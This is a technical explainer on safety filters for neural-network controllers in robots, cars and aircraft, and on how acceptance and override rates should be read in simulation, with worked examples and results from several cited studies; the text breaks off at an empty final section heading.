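# Safety filters for learned controllers: what override rates measure in simulation and on hardware

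## How a safety filter works

A safety filter is software that checks each of a controller's commands before the machine carries it out. It passes on commands that keep the machine within stated limits and corrects or replaces the rest. Such filters run on drones, cars, robot arms and aircraft. They are called "run time assurance" in aerospace, "shields" in reinforcement learning, and "safety filters" in much of control engineering. Papers that pair a filter with a neural network often report how many of the network's commands the filter passed unchanged. Researchers interpret that number differently because of what the filter computes at each step.

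The F-16 fighter carries a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these filters, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works with a neural network in place of the pilot, because the filter does not depend on how the controller arrives at its commands.

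### The control loop

A digital controller works in cycles. At the start of each cycle, sensors measure the machine's *state*, a set of numbers such as position, speed and heading that is enough to predict what the machine will do next. The controller uses the state to compute a *command*, such as a motor force or a steering angle, which the machine holds until the next cycle. The time between commands is the *control period*. *Constraints* define which states and commands are allowed. For example, two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, and a motor must not exceed its torque limit. A safety filter takes the controller's output as a proposed command and returns the command that the machine receives. The filter checks the proposal using a *prediction model*, a set of equations that gives the next state from the current state and a command.

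A learned controller is a neural network that maps measurements to commands. Its designers may train it to imitate an expert, to collect reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or to minimise a loss computed from a model of the machine. None of these methods rules out a bad command. In reinforcement learning, a collision usually just lowers the score, so a network that crashes occasionally can still score well on average. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026), for example, the simulated vehicle gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a crash. A network trained by imitation never copies its expert exactly, so it may violate constraints that the expert always respects. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) found such violations in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control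 with safety-augmented neural networks* when they applied the network's commands without checking them.

Learned controllers can work well most of the time and still fail dangerously. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for safe robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a data-driven controller fly a drone in a figure of eight. It kept close to the path on many laps but strayed dangerously on some. Testing could in principle show how rare such failures are, but meeting aviation standards this way would take an impractical number of flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation rule that a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. With a filter, engineers can prove safety through a smaller component, and the proof still holds when someone retrains the network.

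### The safe set

When a system has momentum, a safety filter must do more than block commands that would break a constraint at the next step, because by then it may be too late for any command to prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but no command can prevent the crash.

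A safety filter must keep the system in the *safe set*, the states from which some permitted sequence of commands satisfies the constraints forever. If a car approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate b, its stopping distance is v²/(2b), and it is in the safe set as long as the distance left is at least that much. The safe set therefore depends on the brakes as well as the wall, and it shrinks as the brakes wear and b falls.

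An engineer who knew the largest possible safe set could define the ideal filter from it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in their review *The Safety Filter*, call this the "perfect" or least-restrictive filter. It overrides a command only if that command would take the machine out of the largest safe set at the next step. However, the computation needed to find this set with the standard numerical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six variables, and most robots have more. Practical filters therefore protect a smaller set that can be computed or checked, and they override some harmless commands as a result. In the extreme case, the protected set contains only the states in which the robot stands still away from obstacles, so the filter keeps the robot safe but never lets it move.

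### Switching to a backup controller

The oldest of the common designs, Simplex, keeps a second controller in reserve. Desai and colleagues describe its parts: an advanced controller that performs well but has no certificate, a safe controller that performs worse and has one, and a decision module that checks the state at regular intervals and picks which of the two is in charge. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues write out, the module uses the prediction model to compute where the proposed command would take the machine one step ahead:

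- if the predicted state lies in the safe set, apply the proposed command;
- otherwise, apply the backup command.

A safety filter's guarantee that the machine stays in the safe set is proved by induction. Engineers choose the set so that the backup controller, started anywhere inside it, keeps the machine inside. The filter passes a proposed command only if the predicted next state is also in the set, and otherwise sends the backup controller's command. Either way, a machine that is in the safe set at one step is still in it at the next. This guarantee holds only as far as the prediction model is accurate.

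Under this design, an override is any step at which the backup is in control. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) writes it as a variable that is 0 for "apply the proposal" and 1 for "apply the backup". The number of overrides also depends on when the filter returns control. An *unlatched* filter returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. A *latched* filter keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met. For example, the F-16 system continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and the decision module of Desai and colleagues waits until the drone has reached an inner region, well clear of the boundary. Every step of that wait counts as an override, including some at which the learned controller's command would have passed the check. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists rules for returning control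 among the requirements of safe switching, along with a region from which recovery is possible and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays.

If the filter returns control early and the learned controller still heads for the boundary, the filter repeatedly interrupts and releases it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) call this chattering in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, and note that the rapid changes can themselves lead to a violation because the prediction model may be wrong for such fast inputs.

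### Finding the nearest safe command

Braking hard is often unnecessary, so a filter can instead compute the smallest change that makes the command safe, usually with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the distance left minus the stopping distance.

The idea goes back to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays in the set if h never decreases at the edge. That is hard to use in a filter, because the condition says nothing until the machine is exactly on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, extend it to the whole set. The command u must satisfy

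dh/dt (x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set h is large, and the machine may approach the edge quickly. Near the edge the permitted speed of approach falls, and at the edge it is zero. If noise pushes the machine slightly outside, h is negative and the same inequality drives it back.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

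minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the permitted commands u, subject to dh/dt (x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Many machines, when commanded by forces or torques, have motion that depends linearly on the command u. For these machines the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to run inside the control loop. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions on a larger machine, the VISTA F-16 jet. Finding a suitable h is the hard part, because every state in the set must have some command within the motors' limits that satisfies the inequality, and no general recipe produces such a function for complicated robots.

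The filter can change a proposed command by anything from the sixth decimal place to a full reversal, so it is not obvious what counts as an override. The natural measurement is the override size, the distance between the command proposed and the command applied. Counting overrides requires choosing a threshold for that size. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts every step at which the filter changed the action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count a correction only when its relative size exceeds a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the system.

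### Checking a plan

Unlike the two previous designs, a plan check does not need a description of the safe set, or of a good part of it, before the machine starts. The filter simulates one step of the proposed command, then some number of further steps under the backup. It accepts the proposal if the whole predicted path respects the constraints and ends in a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise it applies the backup. Hsu and colleagues apply this to a robot in an unmapped building, where the filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake to a full stop within the space it has already seen to be free.

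This works indefinitely, although the simulation covers only a few seconds, because every accepted command comes with an escape route. If the next proposal fails the check, the route from the previous step is still available. However, the method depends on prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the longer the simulated path, the more an error in the model or the measurement can distort its end.

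This simple form again gives a yes or no. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, combine the plan check with a smallest correction. Their filter searches over whole plans that end in the safe terminal set and picks the one whose first command is nearest to the proposal. When it finds no such plan, it follows the rest of the last one. They define a proposal as certified when the filter returns it unchanged and continued use of the filter keeps the system safe with the required probability. In practice, deciding whether a proposal is unchanged also requires a threshold, because a numerical solver seldom returns exactly the number it received. Hose and colleagues instead have the network supply the entire plan, which the filter then tests for both cost and safety.

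### A car and a wall

To illustrate the counting, suppose a car drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.05 s. The learned controller always proposes "keep going". The example assumes exact measurements and brakes that respond instantly. Real cars have measurement error and braking delay, which change the calculations.

In one period the car covers 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m. Its stopping distance is 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m. The filter accepts "keep going" if the car could still stop after one more period, which requires at least 0.6 m. If the car starts 3 m away, the filter accepts at 3.0 m, 2.9 m, 2.8 m and so on down to 0.6 m, for a total of 25 decisions. At 0.5 m it rejects the proposal and brakes, and the car stops just at the wall half a second (ten periods) later. A switch to a backup controller and a plan check behave identically here, since both use the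 same backup and the safe set is exactly the set of states from which braking works.

A barrier filter intervenes earlier and brakes gently at first. Suppose h is the distance left minus the stopping distance, and α(h) is 4h, where the 4 is in units of one per second. At 2 m/s, "keep going" satisfies the inequality only while h is at least 0.5 m, or until the car is 1.0 m from the wall. The filter therefore accepts 21 decisions instead of 25. At 0.9 m it imposes a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², which builds up to about 3 m/s² before it fades. An engineer who counts only corrections above 1 m/s² would record 22 acceptances before the first override. A larger α would let the car come closer and then brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran switching and barrier filters on a similar model, with the same full-throttle command and ten decisions a second. The barrier filters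 were slightly more conservative because of the α term.

### Acceptance rate and override rate

The *acceptance rate* is the share of control steps at which the machine receives the learned controller's command unchanged. The *override rate* is one minus the acceptance rate. Intervention rate, activation rate and fallback rate are other names for the override rate or close variants of it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives a general formula for robots that stop or call for help, which is the fraction of steps with an active intervention in each run, averaged over the runs.

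In the car's case, the switching filter accepts 25 of the 35 decisions before the car stands still, a rate of 71%. The rate can change even when the network and the filter stay the same. If the car starts 6 m away, the filter accepts 55 of 65 decisions, or 85%. If the car starts at the original distance but the recording continues to 100 decisions, with the controller still proposing to drive forward and the filter still holding the brake, the rate drops to 25%. A report of the rate therefore has to specify the starting states and the task, including when a run ends. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of car-following controllers, does this. It divides fallback steps by observed steps and reports that the braking runs begin with both cars at 15 m/s and 32 m apart, that random offsets alter the speeds by up to 1.5 m/s and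 the gap by up to 15%, and that a run ends early if the gap shrinks to half a metre.

The starting states and the task also matter because they affect which states the machine visits. Stolz and colleagues average their intervention rate over the states visited with the filter running. The filter itself affects which states these are, since each override sends the machine somewhere the network alone would not have gone. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which places a filter behind networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motions, warns that interventions can carry such a network away from the situations in its training demonstrations. The network may then propose worse actions, and the filter rejects more of them.

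The report must also state the control period. If the car decides only every 0.5 s, it travels a metre per decision, and the filter can accept a command only when the wall is at least 1.5 m away. It accepts at 3 m and 2 m, then brakes once and stops half a metre short of the wall. The acceptance rate is 67%, close to the earlier 71%, but the number of overrides has fallen from ten to one. For a filter that corrects commands, the report must also give the threshold on override size, in the units of the command or as a fraction of it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* asks for the detector's specification and calibration data, because intervention figures are highly sensitive to calibration and threshold.

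## Acceptance as a measure of the learned controller

The acceptance rate can be read as a score for the network: the more of its commands reach the machine unchanged, the better the network. This reading is most convincing when the filter is proven to prevent violations. Engineers usually compare the safety of controllers by counting violations, but behind a proven filter every network has a count of zero, even one that outputs random numbers. The acceptance rate still separates good networks from bad ones. It ranges from zero, where the backup drives the machine and removing the network would change nothing, to 100%, where the network drives alone.

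When the filter accepts every command in a run, the machine receives the same commands that it would have received without a filter. Given the same start and disturbances, the unfiltered network would therefore have been safe on that run too. So the share of runs without an override is a lower bound on the share of runs in which the network is safe by itself. Acceptance is also easy to measure, because software can log it while the machine works and no expert has to supply the right answer.

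Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) treat acceptance as a measure of the learned controller when they present their results in *Towards Safe Learning-Based Non-Linear Model Predictive Control through Recurrent Neural Network Modeling*. They write that if the network's proposals are useful, "the filter should apply most of them" while the cost stays close to that of a full numerical solver. Their study builds on a filter that Hose and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal version in 2025. Both groups report acceptance and also run their networks without a filter, so readers can compare acceptance with the unfiltered results.

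### Choosing between a new plan and the old one

The networks in both studies replace *model predictive control*, in which a solver searches at every control step for the sequence of N commands that satisfies the constraints at the lowest predicted cost. The machine carries out the first command, and the solver starts again from the new state. The cost of a plan is the sum of a *stage cost* for each step, which grows with the distance from the target and the control effort, and a terminal cost for the plan's final state. The search is often too slow for real use. The simulated quadcopter of Hose and colleagues needs a new command every 0.1 s, but their solver typically took about 1.6 s to find a plan. Running their network and checking its output took 0.2 ms.

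Hose and colleagues train the network on a large set of the solver's plans. It then works with the filter in a loop:

1. The network reads the current state and outputs a plan of N commands (ten in both of their examples).
2. The filter simulates the plan with the prediction model and tests every predicted state and every command against the constraints.
3. It tests whether the plan ends in the *terminal set*, a small region around the target in which a simple feedback law, the terminal controller, provably respects the constraints for ever.
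4. If the plan passes both tests, the filter compares its cost with the cost of the backup plan and keeps the cheaper of the two. If the plan fails, the filter keeps the backup.
5. The machine receives the first command of the plan that the filter kept.
6. The filter prepares the next backup. It deletes the command just applied, shifts the others forward, and adds at the end the command that the terminal controller would give in the plan's final state.

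The loop needs one safe plan to start from, which serves as the first backup.

The safety proof is the usual induction for a plan check. If the prediction model is exact, the machine arrives in the state that the kept plan predicted. The rest of that plan is therefore still safe, and the added command keeps the machine in the terminal set. If the network had random weights, the machine would follow the first backup to the terminal set, and the terminal controller would then take over.

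The cost comparison in step 4 has a different purpose, which is to make the machine reach its target. Without it, a network could propose one safe plan after another and never arrive. Let V(t) be the predicted cost of the plan that the filter keeps at step t, and ℓ(t) the stage cost of the command applied at that step. Shifting the plan removes ℓ(t) from the total and changes the cost at the end. Engineers choose the terminal cost so that the change at the end never adds anything. The backup at the next step therefore costs at most V(t) − ℓ(t). Since the filter never keeps a plan that costs more than the backup,

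V(t+1) ≤ V(t) − ℓ(t).

Adding this up over all steps shows that the total stage cost cannot exceed V(0), which is finite. The stage costs must therefore shrink towards zero, and the machine approaches the target.

The filter can override a safe plan because, as Hose and colleagues point out, any plan that passes the tests in steps 2 and 3 would be safe to apply. The acceptance rate can also understate how many of the applied commands came from the network. Suppose the filter accepts the network's plan at time step 10 and rejects the next three. At time steps 11, 12 and 13, the machine then carries out the second, third and fourth commands of the plan from time step 10. The log records three overrides, although the network computed all four commands. In this design, the acceptance rate measures how often a new plan replaces an older one, which the network may also have computed.

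The argument for using acceptance as a score also depends on the proof, which similar systems may lack. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner built on a diffusion model, a network that produces plans by refining random noise. The controller checks the candidate plans and applies the first command of one that passes. If none passes, it runs a limited number of extra sampling rounds, then continues the previous plan for a limited number of steps, and finally applies the first command of whichever plan violates the constraints least. These fallbacks carry no guarantee, so a network that often fails the check may also cause violations, which makes the violation count informative again. The acceptance rate would also rise with the number of extra rounds the designers allow.

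### A reactor and a quadcopter

Hose and colleagues tested their filter on two simulated systems. One is a stirred-tank chemical reactor with two state variables and one command, for which a network of about 3,000 parameters was enough. The other is a quadcopter with ten state variables that must settle at a point 14.5 cm from a wall without tilting more than 20 degrees. Its network has about a million parameters. Both networks learned to copy a solver whose plans kept some distance from the constraints, so that small copying errors would not make a plan unsafe. The test runs started in random states from which the solver could find a plan.

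With the filter, every run on both machines was safe. The other results of Hose and colleagues differ sharply between the machines:

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs without the filter | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Steps on which the backup was applied | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Rejections involving a state constraint | 0.2% | 72.5% |
| Rejections involving the terminal set | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Rejections involving cost | 99.9% | 40.6% |

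The percentages for the reasons can add up to more than 100 because a plan can fail for several reasons at once.

The quadcopter's network had a much higher acceptance rate than the reactor's (about 92% against 51%), but without a filter it broke a constraint far more often (in about 15% of runs against 0.1%). Because the networks control different machines, this comparison cannot establish that acceptance would misrank two networks on the same task. It does show that a low acceptance rate is not enough to conclude that a network is dangerous, nor a high one to conclude that it is safe without a filter.

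Separating the rejections by reason resolves the contradiction. In the reactor, 0.2% of the 48.8% of steps rejected involved a state constraint, or about 0.1% of all steps. In the quadcopter, 72.5% of the 8.16% rejected did, or about 5.9% of all steps. Counting only these overrides makes the quadcopter's network appear more dangerous, which agrees with the unfiltered runs. A single acceptance figure does not show this difference.

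The filter probably rejects so many of the reactor network's plans on cost because the backup plan is hard to match. The filter always keeps the lower-cost plan, so the backup is the remainder of the best recent plan. A new plan has to match it despite the network's errors in imitating the solver. Near the target, both plans have almost zero cost, so a tiny error can decide the comparison. The network could therefore lose about half of the comparisons even if its plans are nearly as good as the solver's.

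### Sampled states and visited states

Feasibility on sampled states can be measured without complete runs, but it can differ from acceptance. Hose and colleagues tested each network on 100,000 states that it had not seen in training and checked one plan per state. More than 99% of the plans for the reactor respected the constraints and ended in the terminal set. Only 72% of the plans for the quadcopter did, whereas the filter accepted 92% in flight. The higher rate in flight is surprising at first, because a plan in flight also has to pass the cost comparison.

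The two figures average over different states. The sampled states cover the whole training range, with the quadcopter up to 2.5 m from the target in each horizontal direction, moving at up to 3 m/s sideways and 5 m/s vertically. Because the state has ten variables, the network's 9.6 million training examples cover this range sparsely, equivalent to about five grid points per variable (5¹⁰ is roughly 9.8 million). A flight may begin in a thinly covered region, but the filtered controller then brings the quadcopter towards the target, so it makes most later decisions near hover, where the network presumably makes fewer mistakes.

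A hypothetical flight shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the filter accepts 72% of the proposals in the first 10 decisions and all of them afterwards. Over 35 decisions, the acceptance rate is (7.2 + 25)/35, or 92%. Over 70 decisions, the same network scores 96%. Both 72% and 92% are valid, because feasibility on sampled states measures how well the network has learned the whole range, while acceptance measures how well it does on the states the filter and the task lead to.

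Neither figure shows whether the network is safe without the filter. The filter checks all ten commands of a plan, but an unfiltered quadcopter carries out only the first and then receives a new plan. A plan that fails the check only because of its later commands may therefore do no harm, which helps explain how a network could fly safely in 84.8% of runs when only 72% of its plans were feasible.

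Conversely, a filter may override only a few decisions of a network that would crash without it, as in one flight that Hose and colleagues plot. The network's plans were feasible for the first 0.6 s. The filter then rejected the network's plans at three steps, and the backup steered the quadcopter clear of the wall. Without the filter, the same network flew the quadcopter into the wall. Three overrides in a recording of 1,000 decisions would give an acceptance rate of 99.7%, so a rate that high is compatible with a crash in every unfiltered run.

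### Relaxing the cost comparison

Clement and colleagues address the rejections that come from cost alone. They simulate a quadcopter near a wall, a chain of masses above a floor, a vehicle among obstacles, and a seven-jointed robot arm reaching into a shelf. Their recurrent network produces the plan one command at a time and carries an internal memory from each command to the next. Under the strict rule that a new plan may not have a higher cost than the backup, the filter applied only 35.7% of the proposals on the vehicle and 4.4% on the arm.

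Their remedy is a tolerance. The filter accepts a plan that passes the safety tests if its cost exceeds the backup's by no more than an amount ε(t). A careless choice of ε(t) would destroy the convergence proof, because the inequality becomes

V(t+1) ≤ V(t) − ℓ(t) + ε(t+1).

If the tolerance were constant, it would eventually exceed the stage cost as the machine neared the target. From then on the predicted cost could stay level or even rise, and the proof would no longer force the machine to arrive. Clement and colleagues therefore tie the tolerance to the stage cost of the preceding step through a factor η, which they set to 0.9. As long as ε(t+1) is at most η times ℓ(t),

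V(t+1) ≤ V(t) − (1 − η) ℓ(t).

If the last step cost 0.5, for example, the tolerance can be at most 0.45, and the predicted cost still falls by at least 0.05. Over all steps, the stage costs now add up to at most V(0)/(1 − η), which is ten times the old limit but still finite. The machine still converges on the target, though the total cost may be higher.

When Clement and colleagues tested this tolerance over 300 episodes, the filter applied 98.3% of the vehicle's proposals and 97.1% of the arm's. On the arm, a single change to the filter's accounting multiplied the acceptance rate by 22, although the network, constraints and task stayed the same. The rate therefore cannot be read as a score for the network. A constant tolerance gave similar acceptance rates, so the rate also does not show whether a filter has a convergence proof.

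The training loss also contributes to high acceptance. Hose and colleagues train by imitation, which penalises the distance between the network's plan and the solver's. This distance is an imperfect guide to the filter's decision, because two plans can be equally far from the solver's plan while only one violates a constraint. Clement and colleagues instead use the prediction model to simulate the plan that the network proposes for a sampled state, and compute the loss from the predicted cost and constraint violations. They also evaluate the states the plan leads to. The training procedure can trace each part of this loss back through the equations of motion to the network's weights, so it needs no solver plans. Because the loss penalises the same things that the filter tests, a network that lowers it should pass more often. Reinforcement learning with a filter in the loop can serve a similar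 aim through trial and error.

The new loss from Clement and colleagues mattered most on the arm. Without a filter, the recurrent network reached the target in 91.3% of episodes after training with this loss, and in none after imitation. The sampled training states for the arm all had motionless joints, so imitation gave no examples of how to continue from a moving state. The new loss covered moving states because it followed the plans forward. The two training methods differed little on the quadcopter and the chain, where both gave success rates between 98% and 99.3%.

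### What the backup achieves alone

In their main evaluation, Clement and colleagues tested three separately trained networks per machine, running 3,000 episodes of at most 100 decisions for each. With the filter, every episode satisfied the constraints and reached the target, and the filter accepted 97.2% to 99.1% of the networks' proposals on average. Without it, the networks violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes.

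In this evaluation, the systems rank in the same order on acceptance and unfiltered success, with the quadcopter highest, followed by the chain, the vehicle and the arm. But from the quadcopter to the arm, acceptance falls by only two percentage points, while unfiltered success falls by eight, from 99.3% to 91.3%. An episode contains up to 100 decisions, and one bad decision can end it, so a small change in acceptance can accompany a large change in how often the network succeeds without the filter.

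Clement and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears directly on the network's contribution. They removed the network and let the machine follow the backup alone. The controller received one plan from the solver at the start, shifted it at every step and added the terminal controller's commands at the end. As a yardstick they used full model predictive control, with a new solver run at every step, and they report the *excess cost*, the percentage by which a controller's total cost exceeds the yardstick's. They then repeated the test with a poor initial plan. To obtain it they multiplied the solver's penalty on control effort by 100, which produced plans that were safe but badly suited to the real objective. The averages are as follows:

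| Machine | Proposals applied, good initial plan | Excess cost from a good plan: network and filter | Excess cost from a good plan: backup alone | Excess cost from a poor plan: network and filter | Excess cost from a poor plan: backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.1% | 0.10% | 1.59% | 0.85% | 11.2% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.88% | 70.6% |
| Vehicle | 98.3% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 18.0% |
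| Robot arm | 97.2% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 5.3% | 71.3% |

When the initial plan was good, the network helped little. On the arm, the filter applied 97.2% of the network's proposals, yet the result was slightly worse than with no network. This can happen because the filter's tolerance allows plans with a slightly higher cost than the backup. The network reduced cost by a few hundredths of a percent on the chain and the vehicle, and by more than one percent only on the quadcopter. Each decision took three to four times as long as with the backup alone, but at less than half a millisecond it was still far quicker than a solver run.

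With a poor initial plan, the same networks reduced the excess cost from 71.3% to 5.3% on the arm and from 70.6% to below 1% on the chain. The filter applied more than 99% of the proposals in these tests. Acceptance on the arm was thus at least 97% with either initial plan, although the network was unnecessary in one case and removed most of the excess cost in the other. The slight rise in acceptance may come from the worse backup, because a new plan passes the cost comparison more easily when the old plan has a high cost.

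These results weaken the inference that a network improved the outcome because the filter applied its commands. Measuring the improvement requires a second set of runs with the backup alone, to compare with the runs that used the network. Hose and colleagues compared their filtered networks with the unfiltered ones and with the solver, but reported no runs with the backup alone. The quadcopter's 92% therefore doesn't show how well the initial plan would have done on its own.

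### How far a measured rate can be from the true one

An acceptance rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate, and Clement and colleagues calculate how far off it can be. For each test episode i, ρᵢ is the share of steps at which the filter applied the network's proposal. If an episode ends early in failure, they count the missing steps as rejections. They fix the network and the filter's settings before drawing n starting states independently from a fixed distribution, so ρ₁, …, ρₙ are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with the same expected value μ, the true acceptance rate.

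Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far the average ρ̄ of such numbers can stray from μ. For any positive s, the probability that ρ̄ exceeds μ by r or more is at most

e^(−snr) · E[e^(s(ρ₁−μ))]ⁿ.

Because each ρᵢ lies in an interval of length 1, the expected value in this expression is at most e^(s²/8). The choice s = 4r makes the resulting bound as small as possible and gives

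P(ρ̄ − μ ≥ r) ≤ e^(−2nr²).

Clement and colleagues want a second statement to hold at the same time, about the gap in cost between the filtered network and full model predictive control. They scale this gap to lie between 0 and 1 and set it to 1 when a run fails. If d is the total probability of error they are willing to accept, each statement can have half of it. Setting e^(−2nr²) equal to d/2 and solving for r gives

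r = √( ln(2/d) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − d, the true acceptance rate is then at least ρ̄ − r, and the true average cost gap is at most r above the measured one. For d = 0.05 and n = 3,000, r = √(ln(40)/6,000) ≈ 0.0248, or about 2.5 percentage points. On the arm, this certifies an expected acceptance rate of at least 94.3% and a cost gap of at most 2.8% for each of the three networks. Halving r would take four times as many episodes.

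The calculation counts episodes because the steps within one episode depend on each other. With up to 100 decisions per episode, 3,000 episodes contain up to 300,000 decisions, and treating them all as independent would make the radius ten times smaller without justification. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, however, because it assumes nothing about how much the episodes vary. On the arm, the acceptance rate had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points between episodes, so the usual normal approximation would put the error of the average at about a tenth of a point.

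Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) earlier applied the same inequality to a learned predictive controller in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. Their safety guarantee was itself statistical, whereas with the filter of Clement and colleagues, safety follows from the proof about the backup, and the statistics cover only acceptance and cost. The bound applies only to one network with one filter, one distribution of starting states and one episode length. With enough episodes, it would have certified the arm's 4.4% under the strict cost rule as firmly as the 97% under the tolerance.

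The acceptance rate also applies only to the simulated machine. In both studies, that machine obeys exactly the equations that the filter uses for its predictions. The old plan, which serves as the backup, therefore stays correct to its last command, and every plan that passes the filter's check is safe to carry out. This makes both the backup and the filter look better than they would on a machine that deviates from the equations. Hose and colleagues list model mismatch as future work. Clement and colleagues plan to move to physical robots, but so far they report the effect of measurement noise only for networks without the filter.

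## Overrides as a measure of the filter's caution

The override rate can also be read as mainly a measure of how cautious the filter is. A filter accepts a command only if it finds a proof that the machine can stay safe, so it may reject a harmless command because it failed to find one. How often this happens depends on the prediction model, the search method and the computing time, none of which the network controls.

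*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a filter that predicts where a proposed command would take a simulated robot, then draws random command sequences from that point. If at least one sequence avoids every obstacle, the filter accepts the command. The paper compares two ways of drawing the sequences. The first spreads them over several groups, so that some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. The second draws them from a single bell curve, so most are similar. On a fixed grid of robot positions, with 757 sequences per decision, the first method produced 4,672 overrides and the second 5,730. At least 1,058 of the second method's overrides (at least 18%) were therefore *false rejections*, overrides of safe commands, because the first method had found a safe way to continue. In a full run with the second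 method, the robot got stuck and never reached its goal.

Park and colleagues also prove a limit on this caution. If the number of sequences N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then whenever the filter overrides, a further random sequence has at most a probability ε of being safe. This statement holds with probability at least 1 − β. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives the 757 sequences used in the test. The bound is relative to the distribution each filter draws from, so it holds for both filters, including the one with 23% more overrides. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

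### Four causes of an override

An override can have at least four causes, and each needs different data to identify it:

| Cause | What happened | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| True hazard | The command would have led to a violation | Run again from the same state without the override: the machine violates a constraint |
| False rejection | The predicted range of outcomes was too wide | Run again without the override: the machine stays safe |
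| Failed performance test | The plan was safe, but the backup had a lower cost | Log which test the plan failed |
| Missed deadline | The check did not finish in time | Log the time of each check |

A good log is enough to identify the last two. Hose and colleagues logged the reasons for the reactor's rejections, so they could trace nearly all of them to cost. The first two are harder to tell apart because the override prevents anyone from seeing what the rejected command would have done.

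In simulation, researchers can run the same situation with and without the filter. Park and colleagues did so with a neural network that controls several vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights. In 100 situations with three vehicles, the network alone caused 4 collisions. With the filter there were none, but it intervened in 8 situations. With four vehicles, the network alone caused 12 collisions and the filter intervened in 21 situations. With five, the numbers were 15 and 38, so 23 of the 38 situations in which the filter intervened would have ended without a collision. These numbers count situations, and a single situation may contain many overrides, some necessary and some not.

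A finer method restarts the simulator at the moment of the decision. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for monitors that raise an alarm when a robot arm seems likely to fail at its task. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the network at regular checkpoints. From each checkpoint they examined, they ran the network several times, with small random disturbances to the arm's commands, and did the same with a scripted recovery manoeuvre. The study contains 128,340 of these runs. Repeating the runs gives a probability of success, while a single rerun gives only one outcome. The alarms concern failed tasks, not violated constraints, but the same procedure would work for overrides. Nobody can restore the exact state of a physical machine, so on hardware the split between true hazards and false rejections remains an estimate.

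### Reachable sets

Many filters predict the machine's motion with a *reachable set*, which contains every state the machine could enter within a given time. A single simulated path can't prove that the machine will avoid the obstacles, because sensors measure the starting state with some error and a real motor responds a little differently from its model. The reachable set covers every starting state, command and disturbance within stated bounds, so if the whole set avoids the obstacles, the machine will too.

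For most nonlinear systems, nobody can compute this set exactly. Filters instead compute a larger set that is certain to contain it, often using boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. A computer can store a box as two numbers per variable and quickly test whether it touches a wall, but boxes often fit badly. If a car's possible positions form a diagonal strip 1 m long and 0.1 m wide, the smallest box around the strip measures 0.78 m by 0.78 m and has six times the strip's area. The next step of the prediction starts from the whole box, including corners that the car cannot reach, so the excess tends to grow with each step. Eventually a box may touch a wall that the car would have missed, and the filter rejects the command.

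Engineers can reduce this excess by using more computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this tradeoff for switching filters. Reachable sets computed while the machine runs make the filter less cautious but take time, while sets computed in advance suit small computers but reduce performance. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) combine the two approaches, starting from a small set verified in advance. At run time, their filter computes the reachable set under the backup controller and lets the machine leave the verified set if the whole reachable set returns to it at some point in the prediction. A filter that checked only the small set would override all of these excursions.

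### A racing car in simulation and on a laboratory track

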